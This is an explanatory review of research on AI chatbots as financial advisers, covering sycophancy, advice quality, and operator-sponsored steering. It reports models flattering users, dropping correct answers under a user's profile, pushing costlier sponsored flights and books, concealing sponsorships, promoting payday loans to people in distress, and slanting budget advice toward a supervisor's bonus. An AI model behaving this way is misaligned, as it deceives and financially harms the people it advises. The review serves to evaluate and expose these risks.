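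The result also depends on whether raters can spot a mistake. If they know the subject well enough to pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 70 percent of the time, accuracy is worth about 0.85 on the same scale. An honest correction then scores higher than a false agreement, and training makes false agreement rarer. But raters who can't tell the difference give accuracy no credit, so false agreement scores higher. Many people who ask about funds probably can't tell, like the less financially literate viewers in Schoar and Sun's experiment, who rated good and bad advice similarly.

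OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT fits this account. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update flattered users too much. It later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

However, ratings may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training: OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The table shows the three models' average results.

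| Type of sycophancy | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or protects the user when giving personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The pre-trained models sided with the user in 72 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance, perhaps because in ordinary writing people who state an opinion usually go on to defend it.

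These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers don't publish intermediate copies. The example answers used in instruction tuning may also come from older chatbots. If those chatbots learned from people's ratings to agree with users, people's approval would still be part of the cause of sycophancy. But Yang and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that a developer could remove it just by changing how people rate answers.

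### Giving in on financial questions

Models often agree with users who are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which users made simple remarks such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the incorrect belief 64 percent of the time on average, with a range of 47 to 95 percent.

Newer models resist direct pressure better, at least on financial questions with a definite answer. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' finances. In one version, the user rejected the model's answer and asked it to try again. In another, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In a third, the researchers added invented details about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. The table gives the share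 of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Question alone | User objects | User proposes a wrong answer | User's profile favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 kept its answers when the user argued but gave far more wrong answers when it had the user's profile. The models often didn't acknowledge that the profile had influenced them; GPT-5.2 did so in 26 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent. If the pattern extends to advice, a chatbot that remembers a user's tastes could cater to them even when the user doesn't mention them.

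The profile test is severe, because the researchers wrote each profile to contradict the correct answer, and some models may have treated the profile as an instruction. When a second model first removed the biased material, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy recovered from 24 to 61 percent. On a harder test, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy did not fall when the profile came with the question, but it fell from 65 to 54 percent when the profile arrived through a memory tool. Zhao and colleagues work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. They tested the models on factual questions, not on whether a user should buy a fund.

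### A chatbot told to change investors' minds

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether a chatbot can correct people's mistaken beliefs about investing. They ran three studies with full-time US workers, and registered their methods and main analyses before collecting data.

Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that they were misconceptions. Two examples were that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns and that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. They then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing, and rated it again at the end. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

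The second study compared four randomly assigned conditions:

- **Correct:** the researchers told the chatbot to persuade the participant of the opposite view. They gave it arguments from finance professors and told it to address the participant's own reasons.
- **Discuss:** they told the chatbot to explore why the participant held the belief, but to stay neutral and not to change the participant's mind in any direction.
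- **Write:** participants wrote out their own reasons, without a chatbot.
- **Distractor:** participants defined some financial terms.

| Condition | Participants | Average change compared with the distractor | Became more convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 144 | −49.1 points | 8.3% |
| Discuss | 198 | +2.4 points | 27.6% |
| Write | 191 | +0.8 points | 19.6% |
| Distractor | 188 | – | 10.8% |

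The correcting chatbot had a very large effect, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Participants' belief in the misconception averaged 56 at the start. The researchers' estimates imply that it fell by about 10 points even in the distractor group, as often happens when people reconsider an extreme answer. In the correction group it ended close to zero, which means the typical participant became unsure about the misconception but didn't reject it.

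Discussing the belief made no detectable difference on average, but more than a quarter of the participants who discussed it moved at least five points further towards the misconception. Since the average barely changed, others must have moved further away from it than they otherwise would have. The increase in hardened beliefs doesn't depend on the five-point cutoff, since moves of 20 points or more towards the misconception were also about 9 percentage points more common than in the distractor group.

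The chatbot wasn't responsible for all of this, because participants who only wrote out their reasons were also more likely than the distractor group to become more convinced. The evidence that discussing the belief with the chatbot was worse than only writing about it is borderline (p = 0.038).

### Why didn't the discussing chatbot object?

One possible reason is that GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers. Ross and colleagues gave it ten pairs of statements, each with a misconception and its correct counterpart, and asked it to rate its agreement with each statement five times. A consistent model would agree with the correct statement about as strongly as it disagreed with the misconception. GPT-4o on average agreed with several of the misconceptions, and some of its ratings swung between agreement and disagreement. No user had expressed a belief in this test, so sycophancy can't explain the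 result. The chatbot could therefore have endorsed the mistake of a person in the discussion group for reasons other than sycophancy.

Ross and colleagues had also told the chatbot to stay neutral, which ordinary users don't do. Without that instruction, a chatbot might correct the same misconception unprompted, or it might endorse it more warmly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a chatbot that a company has told to be neutral than about chatbots in general.

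Ross and colleagues conclude that an explicit aim to correct the user is necessary. Their design can't establish this, because the correcting chatbot also had the professors' arguments, and the researchers report that only participants in the correction group had a conversation with several exchanges. A chatbot with the same arguments and as many exchanges, but no instruction to persuade, might have done nearly as well.

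The researchers also excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the correction group. This removed 41 of 185 participants, who may have been the least interested in what the chatbot said. If those 41 had changed no more than the distractor group, the average effect would fall from 49 points to about 38, which is still large.

### Did the correction last, and for whom?

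The evidence on whether corrections last comes from the first study. In it, 239 participants talked to the correcting chatbot about a misconception and a neutral statement, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement. The correction was still detectable ten days later, but only 114 of 278 people returned. They resembled the others in age, income and financial literacy, but may have been more interested in the subject. The follow-up didn't include anyone who had used the discussing chatbot, so it is unclear whether hardened beliefs lasted.

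People who considered themselves less financially sophisticated changed their minds more and found the chatbot more credible. Schoar and Sun found something similar, but their less literate viewers were just as easy to persuade of the case for active funds. Ross and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that argued for a misconception, but one might well have persuaded the same people.

The third study tested whether the chatbot should match its language to the user's knowledge. Matched arguments reduced belief by about 54 points. The reduction was about 29 points smaller when arguments were pitched too low, and about the same when they were pitched too high.

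That result is less secure. There were seven levels of sophistication, and a mismatched argument had to be at least three levels away from the participant's own, so only participants of at least average sophistication could receive arguments that were too low for them. The first study had already found that such people change their minds less. The researchers also kept only 44 percent of the matched group, compared with 80 percent of the group whose arguments were too low.

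Apart from the ten-day follow-up, all three studies measured what people said minutes after a conversation, and none measured what they did with their money. Participants discussed the misconception they believed most strongly, so the average effect may look larger than it would for a typical belief. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might object to misconceptions more consistently.

### Bad recommendations that nobody asked for

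In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) tested how chatbots advise users who express no mistaken belief. In the main setup, they asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini to advise an imaginary user who had $10,000 to invest, was 15, 30 or 50 years old, and was willing to take few, some or many risks. They asked ten times for each combination of chatbot, age and risk level, which produced 270 portfolios. They then compared these with a low-cost fund that owns shares around the world.

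Winder and colleagues report that the models' portfolios were riskier in five ways: they had too much money in American shares, had too much in a few sectors, tended to follow recent trends, relied too much on active investing and had higher costs. Prompts designed to reduce these problems only partly worked. They attribute the pattern to training data that overrepresent American companies, popular sectors and recent events.

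This explanation is plausible, but the study compared finished chatbots and didn't vary their training data. The request for a table of investments with ticker symbols, the short codes that identify stocks and funds on an exchange, may also have encouraged the models to list individual stocks. The models are now several generations old.

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. With no sponsor involved, the models repeatedly recommended the same products, notably Apple and Microsoft shares. Their average Gini index was 0.94, on a scale where 0 means a model recommends every product equally often and values near 1 mean it recommends almost nothing but a few products.

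A high score is more worrying for individual stocks than for funds, because with stocks it means that many people are making the same concentrated bet. A model that sent nearly everyone to the same cheap index fund would also score close to 1, but it would serve most of its users well.

### Textbook advice from newer models

Choukhmane and colleagues got much better results with GPT-5.2. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept the requests from 952 of them. They then simulated people who followed the model's advice every year from age 22 to 89, while wages, jobs and markets changed. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

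The advice broadly matched what economists recommend. A third of the respondents owned no shares, but nearly everyone who followed the advice would eventually own some, mainly through diversified funds. Under the advice, shares made up about 65 percent of savings on average, with that figure declining after about age 45, and almost everyone had more than $10,000 saved by age 30. Many users were also advised to buy individual stocks or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, but each kind averaged only 2 to 3 percent of the savings of those who held it.

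Much of the benefit would come from following the advice for years. A single round of advice would raise the share of respondents who own stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The contrast with Winder and colleagues' results shows that training on what people write about money doesn't have to produce bad portfolios. It doesn't prove that newer models are better, because the two studies used different requests and standards. Choukhmane and colleagues also didn't plant mistaken beliefs in the requests, so GPT-5.2 may give good advice to someone with an open question and still go along with someone who is sure of the wrong answer.

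### Simple rules and missing circumstances

GPT-5.2 did less well when good advice depended on details, and it relied on familiar rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and more than 98 percent of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were 4 percent of savings or less. When simulated users lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model had them cut their spending by about as much, even if they had enough savings to cut less.

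GPT-5.2 also seldom told users to rebalance, which means selling some of what has grown to restore the planned mix. If a user holds $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20 percent, shares go from 60 to 64 percent of the portfolio. GPT-5.2 would typically say where to put new savings and leave the existing holdings alone. Households also tend to leave their holdings alone, but the model's advice had about twice as much inertia as their behaviour.

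Users could avoid some of these problems by giving more detail in their requests. When the researchers supplied full financial details and asked for professional planning advice, GPT-5.2 used fewer rules of thumb and handled job losses better, but it still didn't rebalance. Most people don't write such requests. Respondents used an average of 43 words to describe their finances, and only about a third gave a dollar amount.

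In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured how much models use the details they do receive. They gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked them to build portfolios from 20 products. They then estimated how well each fact about the client predicted the portfolio and converted these estimates into shares that add up to 1. They measured concentration as the sum of the squared shares.

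For the amount that GPT-4o put in shares, the concentration was 0.78. A model would get this score if it gave 88 percent of the weight to the client's stated risk tolerance and 3 percent to each of four other facts (0.88² + 4 × 0.03² ≈ 0.78). A model that weighted five facts equally would score 0.20. The newer GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly, but across most of the models, stated risk tolerance still had 57 to 88 percent of the weight and income had very little.

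Risk tolerance should matter a great deal, and no formula gives the correct weights for it and other factors. But a model that considers little else could put a self-described risk-taker's house deposit into shares. Some British bank advisers made a similar mistake with clients who needed their money in three or four years. The model's mistake can look like sycophancy because it accepts the user's self-description, but the user hasn't said anything false.

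Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but it also led the three GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios.

GPT-5.2's advice also depended on the user's stated gender, which arguably shouldn't matter. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label to otherwise identical requests, the model recommended that men put a larger share in diversified stock funds. The label accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice that men and women received, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote.

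### Models compared with human advisers

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared the portfolios that 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini chose for the same ten fictional clients. Each adviser and model chose one of seven portfolios for each client, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). The human advisers' choices averaged 3.68. When the models were given no information about the advisers, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

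Baeckström and Matkovskyy regard this caution as costly. They assume that each step up the scale adds about one percentage point to the expected yearly return, so clients would give up about 0.2 points a year with ChatGPT and 1.2 with Gemini. But they also assume that a step up adds very little long-term risk, and on those assumptions almost any cautious advice will look like a mistake.

The human advisers were biased too. Those who held more shares themselves reported that their real clients also held more, and they were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. ChatGPT showed almost no such pattern when the researchers gave it an adviser's personal details, while Gemini showed a strong one. The human advisers may not represent those most people meet, because they answered in 2019 and early 2020, years before the models, and many of their clients were very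 rich.

Choukhmane and colleagues also cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues (2026), who found that models responded far more to a client's stated attitude to risk than human advisers did. This could make the models' advice more personal, or it could reflect the crude rule that Ross and Lo describe. The models' recommendations also varied considerably from one answer to the next.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), a human expert was better than an AI model at finding out what clients wanted. Students played investors with particular preferences and talked to either the expert or Llama-3.1 8B, a small model. The expert identified 85 percent of the preferences and the model 70 percent. Their scores were close for two of the three investor types, but for the risk-taking investor, whose preferences were easy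 to confuse, the expert scored 89 percent and the model 53 percent. The comparison included only one expert, who had nine conversations, and today's leading models are much more capable than the one tested.

None of the clients in these comparisons had a mistaken belief for an adviser to correct, so the comparisons can't show whether a model would have done better than the Boston advisers with a client who was chasing returns.

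### Do people follow the advice?

People seem fairly willing to follow a chatbot's advice, at least partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean workers to divide an imaginary pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each worker then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o and could revise their choice.

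Eighty-one percent made changes. Overall, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 80 percent in risky products and the other 30 percent, the two groups would have ended up about 18 percentage points apart. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

This is a much stronger response than the German brokerage got when it offered its customers unbiased advice. But the Korean workers saw the recommendation whether they wanted it or not, and no real savings were at stake. Following the advice also changed how much risk they took without detectably improving their return for that risk. The two models had given substantially different advice from the same information, and the risk a person chose depended partly on which model's advice they saw.

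Takayanagi and colleagues found that an AI adviser needs good information about its user. Participants ranked four stocks after discussing them with the model, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Participants scored 0.11 with a model that had no information about their preferences and 0.48 with one that had identified most of them correctly. When the model had their preferences wrong, they scored −0.23, which means they tended to prefer the stocks the expert ranked lower.

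Participants trusted the personalised model about as much as the one that knew nothing about them. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to use a model with an outgoing personality than a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the outgoing one (0.12 compared with 0.26). With only about 30 people in each comparison, that difference in rankings could easily be due to chance. But as with the Australian retirees who were pleased with poor advice, these users' ratings would be a poor guide for training an AI financial adviser on user approval.

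## What does an AI adviser recommend when its operator profits from the choice?

In recent experiments, most chatbots often recommended an expensive sponsored product when their operator (the company deploying them) asked them to favour its sponsors. Chatbots told to persuade shoppers got them to choose sponsored products far more often than a search page that listed those products first. But nearly all of this evidence comes from flights and books. The best-documented case involving investments is an older automated service that kept its clients' money in cash because the service's owner earned income from it.

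### How a commercial interest reaches the advice

Suppose a fund company runs a chatbot, and a customer with $80,000 asks it for a fund of American shares. The company could promote its own expensive fund in several ways:

- It can write a system prompt, which the customer doesn't see, telling the chatbot to give that fund priority.
- It can train the chatbot on which answers led to sales. The preference is then part of the model, and there is no instruction for an investigator to find.
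- It can sell placement, either as an ad beside the answer or as a sponsored result that reaches the chatbot through a search or another tool. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that feed ads to AI agents.
- It can limit the list of products, so that the chatbot compares funds fairly but only among those the company sells.
- It can choose the questions. A chatbot that asks about convenience and never about cost will learn nothing that counts against an expensive fund.

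An operator may be able to add ads with little loss in the quality of a model's answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Ads that Talk Back* that prompting models to include ads lowered their scores by roughly 2 percent on certain tests.

Chatbot makers already earn money from advertising. Google put ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats a report that the ChatGPT ads were bringing in about $100 million a year within six weeks, though that figure doesn't separate financial products from the rest. A chatbot with its own checkout could also charge for each sale. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites OpenAI's launch of a checkout inside ChatGPT in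 September 2025 and a Perplexity feature called Instant Buy. A bank or broker with its own chatbot could earn money from it in the same ways as from human advisers, including commissions, fund fees and interest on customers' cash.

An ad in a separate box doesn't change the model's answer, but an instruction in the system prompt can. Most of the experiments below tested such instructions, so they show what an operator could do with these models, not how ChatGPT's ads work.

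### A hint in the system prompt

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested that the model favour a few randomly chosen airlines that paid the site a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In another test, the user had already decided to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight. The table shows five of the models, with rates averaged over wealthier and poorer users and over different reasoning settings.

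| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | Hid the sponsorship when doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. (Wu and colleagues report lower figures in their text than in their table for how often it mentioned one.) The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but some models praised the sponsored flight more warmly. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95 percent of the replies that mentioned one.

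The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users whose details suggested they were well off (64 percent of the time, on average) than to those who seemed poorer (49 percent). When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21 percent of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47 percent of the time on average, with a range of 17 to 81 percent, and the OpenAI models recommended it 53 percent of the time. So the behaviour isn't limited to the models that Wu and colleagues chose.

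The exact percentages are less certain, because both teams used another AI model to classify the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the model. The three models disagreed even more about whether a reply concealed the sponsorship, so the last column of the table is the least reliable.

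### Does the size of the commission matter?

A human adviser has more reason to mislead a client when the commission is larger. To see whether this holds for a model, Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with different commission rates and levels of user wealth. The table shows how often the model recommended the expensive flight.

| Commission to the site | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $200,000 |
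|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 90% |

The recommendations depended enormously on the user's wealth and hardly at all on the commission. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with most of their models responding to what the user could afford but less consistently to what the site would earn. If this is typical, a cap on commissions might change a salesperson's advice directly, but it would change a model's advice only by giving the operator less reason to write the instruction.

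An operator can also instruct the model to put the customer first, but this doesn't always work. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight when told to consider only the customer's interests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend it in nearly every case, often in more than 90 percent of replies. The researchers don't explain why. In Maier and colleagues' test, the same kind of instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent.

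### Payday loans

The only financial product in either study was the payday loan, a small, short-term loan with very high charges. At $15 per $100 every two weeks, someone who borrows $300 and keeps renewing the loan for a year pays $1,170 in charges and still owes the $300.

Wu and colleagues tested how models advise a user in serious financial trouble. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", which gave it an easy reason to leave them out. Claude Opus 4.5 left them out of at least 99 percent of its replies. Each of the other nine models tested suggested the lenders more than 60 percent of the time, and some did every time.

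Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 replies, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 randomly chosen replies and concluded that such mistakes affected fewer than 2 percent. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even if none of them contained a mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent. Correcting for an error of that size would still leave an alarming result.

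Claude's refusals show that a model can follow a sponsor's instructions in one case and reject them in another. That judgement is easier to make about a notorious product than about an expensive active fund.

### Can users protect themselves?

Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message about flights. The table shows how often the models then recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

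| What the user added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request almost eliminated the problem, whichever model classified the replies. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for a neutral comparison table, but their request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well without the table. The experiment can't show what a table would achieve alone.

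This matters for investing because many people don't know that fees should be one of their main criteria. A user who asks for the cheapest fund that tracks the whole market already knows most of what a good adviser would tell them. Asking the AI to disregard sponsors is more promising because the user only needs to be suspicious, but they still have to think of asking.

No request from the user can help if the operator controls which products the chatbot can recommend. Suppose a fund company's chatbot can recommend only three of its own funds, which charge 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 percent a year. A neutral table would lead the user to the 0.9 percent fund. It would omit another company's index fund, which might charge 0.05 percent and save someone with $80,000 about $680 a year.

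Maier and colleagues argue that their remedy does not extend to payday loans, because a person in financial distress is in no position to compare products. That is plausible, but they tested the requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether a similar request would have stopped the models from promoting the loans.

### What happens when the chatbot tries to persuade

Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend but not how people respond. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

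| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

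Talking to a chatbot detectably changed participants' choices only when the chatbot had been told to persuade them. Fewer than a quarter of the participants in that group noticed any bias. The chatbots seldom invented facts. More often, they added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more. A chatbot selling an expensive fund could do the same by dwelling on an index fund's dull performance in a good year for technology shares.

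The labels had little effect, though the study can't rule out a moderate one. The labelled group picked sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 12 points. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed slightly. Labels like these show users which product is sponsored, but not which of the chatbot's arguments to distrust. More than half of the participants who had seen a warning and labels still chose a book the chatbot was promoting.

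The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded, even though two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had often resisted Wu and colleagues' mild suggestion. Whether a model resists a hint may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to an order. The two tasks also differed in how much harm they could do, since one random e-book is usually no worse than another.

For the same reason, the participants probably lost little. They could give up their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it. The groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

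A fund with higher fees would cost customers more than an e-book. If an AI adviser were as persuasive about funds as about books, about 39 more of every 100 customers would choose the sponsored fund than if they had used a search page. If each of those 39 had $80,000 invested and paid an extra percentage point in fees, together they would pay about $31,000 more a year. Salvi and colleagues stress that they tested only e-books and call financial products an open question.

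### Steering by asking the wrong question

A chatbot can also lead users to the wrong product without praising it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. One model asked the shopper a question about what mattered to them, and another recommended a product based on the answer. Only the model asking the question knew which product was sponsored.

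In an investing version of one of Li's examples, a client gives 68 percent of the weight to low fees, 22 percent to being able to phone someone and 10 percent to a good app.

| | Low fees (68%) | Phone service (22%) | App (10%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fund | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Sponsored fund | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5.5 |

The chatbot asks the client whether phone service or the app matters more. The client chooses phone service, which makes the sponsored fund look like the better match. Neither has said anything false, and the recommendation follows from the client's answer.

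Li compared three versions in 40 cases. With a neutral question, the shopper ended up with the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. The share was still 40 percent when Li told the first model that the platform would benefit from a particular sale but asked the model to stay helpful, because it kept asking about the features that distinguished the two products. The share rose to 70 percent only when Li ordered the model to leave out the rival's main strength. This order made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

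This test was small and artificial, with no human shoppers and one template for all the product categories. It gives no reason to think that chatbots ask slanted questions unprompted, but it does show how an auditor could miss such questions. An AI model that reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the omission only when it separately assessed whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

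### Serving the boss without being told to

In the studies described so far, the operator gave the model some instruction about sponsors. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model would favour the person it reports to without being told to. Eight models advised an invented company on whether to cut its spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the cases the forecast was slightly above that target, and in the other half it was $30,000 below, so a cut could secure the bonus. The models reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and all had instructions to be objective.

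When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the budget on average. Models that reported to the auditor recommended an extra 4.3 percent, although they had no tie to the chief executive. The difference of 3.8 percentage points, or about $2,900 on a $75,000 budget, is only borderline evidence of loyalty (one-sided p = 0.065). A follow-up with four models gave a clearer result. The effect was 8 points larger when the bonus went to the model's supervisor than when it went to another executive.

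Five of the eight models cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at stake. The other three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Imas works at Google DeepMind, so he has an interest in how Google's models appear, although the paper's overall conclusion is unflattering to AI developers.

The experiment concerns company budgets rather than advice to households. It raises the possibility that an AI financial adviser could favour its operator merely because the documents it works with include, for example, a sales target. Nobody has yet shown this in retail advice.

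### Is ChatGPT bad at selling?

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) argues that general-purpose chatbots advise buyers rather than sell to them. Tannenbaum searched 279 replies to people asking what to buy, and none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In more recent replies from GPT-5.4, such phrases appeared for about 10 percent of prompts that mentioned buying or booking, but for none that only asked for a recommendation.

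These counts are weak evidence about steering, because a model can recommend a sponsor's flight at twice the price without using any of the phrases on Tannenbaum's list. Tannenbaum accepts that counting phrases doesn't measure successful selling. The 279 replies also date from 2023 to mid-2025, before ChatGPT carried ads, so they show how the models behaved when their maker had no sponsor.

His employer also benefits if businesses believe that ordinary chatbots can't sell. He works for the research arm of AISO Boost, which has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent. The paper cites his own field study, in which Javo won 21.6 percent more customers from engaged website visitors than a general-purpose model did.

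If the title means that general-purpose models can't sell, Salvi and colleagues' results contradict it, because their models sold books very effectively when told to. The claim is more plausible for chatbots without sales instructions, and Tannenbaum's own small experiment supports that reading. With instructions to sell, a model proposed a next step in all five invented scenarios, compared with two of five without them, but it was no better at choosing the right product. In one scenario, the buyer thought they might outgrow an office within six months, and the model with sales instructions recommended a 24-month contract.

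### How different are funds from flights?

Apart from the payday loans, none of these experiments tested a financial product. Wu and colleagues' main results concern flights, as do those of Maier and colleagues. Salvi and colleagues studied books, Li used goods such as headphones and tents, and So and Imas studied company budgets.

Steering might work better with funds than with tickets. A traveller can see that one ticket costs $1,300 and another $600, but an investor may not notice the difference between yearly fees of 1 percent and 0.05 percent.

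Steering could also be weaker with funds than with books, because financial firms have legal duties that booksellers don't. A fund is also a larger purchase, so some clients will check the advice elsewhere. None of these experiments gave the user a false belief about the products, so they can't show what a model does when the user's mistake favors one product and the operator profits from another. A test with funds would have to include a mistaken client.

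### Schwab's cash

A robo-adviser is an online service that chooses and manages a portfolio by fixed rules. Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage, launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. The service put part of each client's money into cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

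The cash made up between 6 and 29.4 percent of clients' assets, according to the order, as reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Suppose a client has $80,000 in the service, with 10 percent in cash. If the bank lends the $8,000 at 4 percent and pays the client 0.5 percent, it keeps $280 a year. That is equivalent to a 0.35 percent annual fee on the whole account, but the client never sees it as a charge.

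Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab's own analyses had shown the cash would, under most market conditions, lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that, according to the SEC, Schwab set the cash level for business reasons and to make up for not charging an advisory fee.

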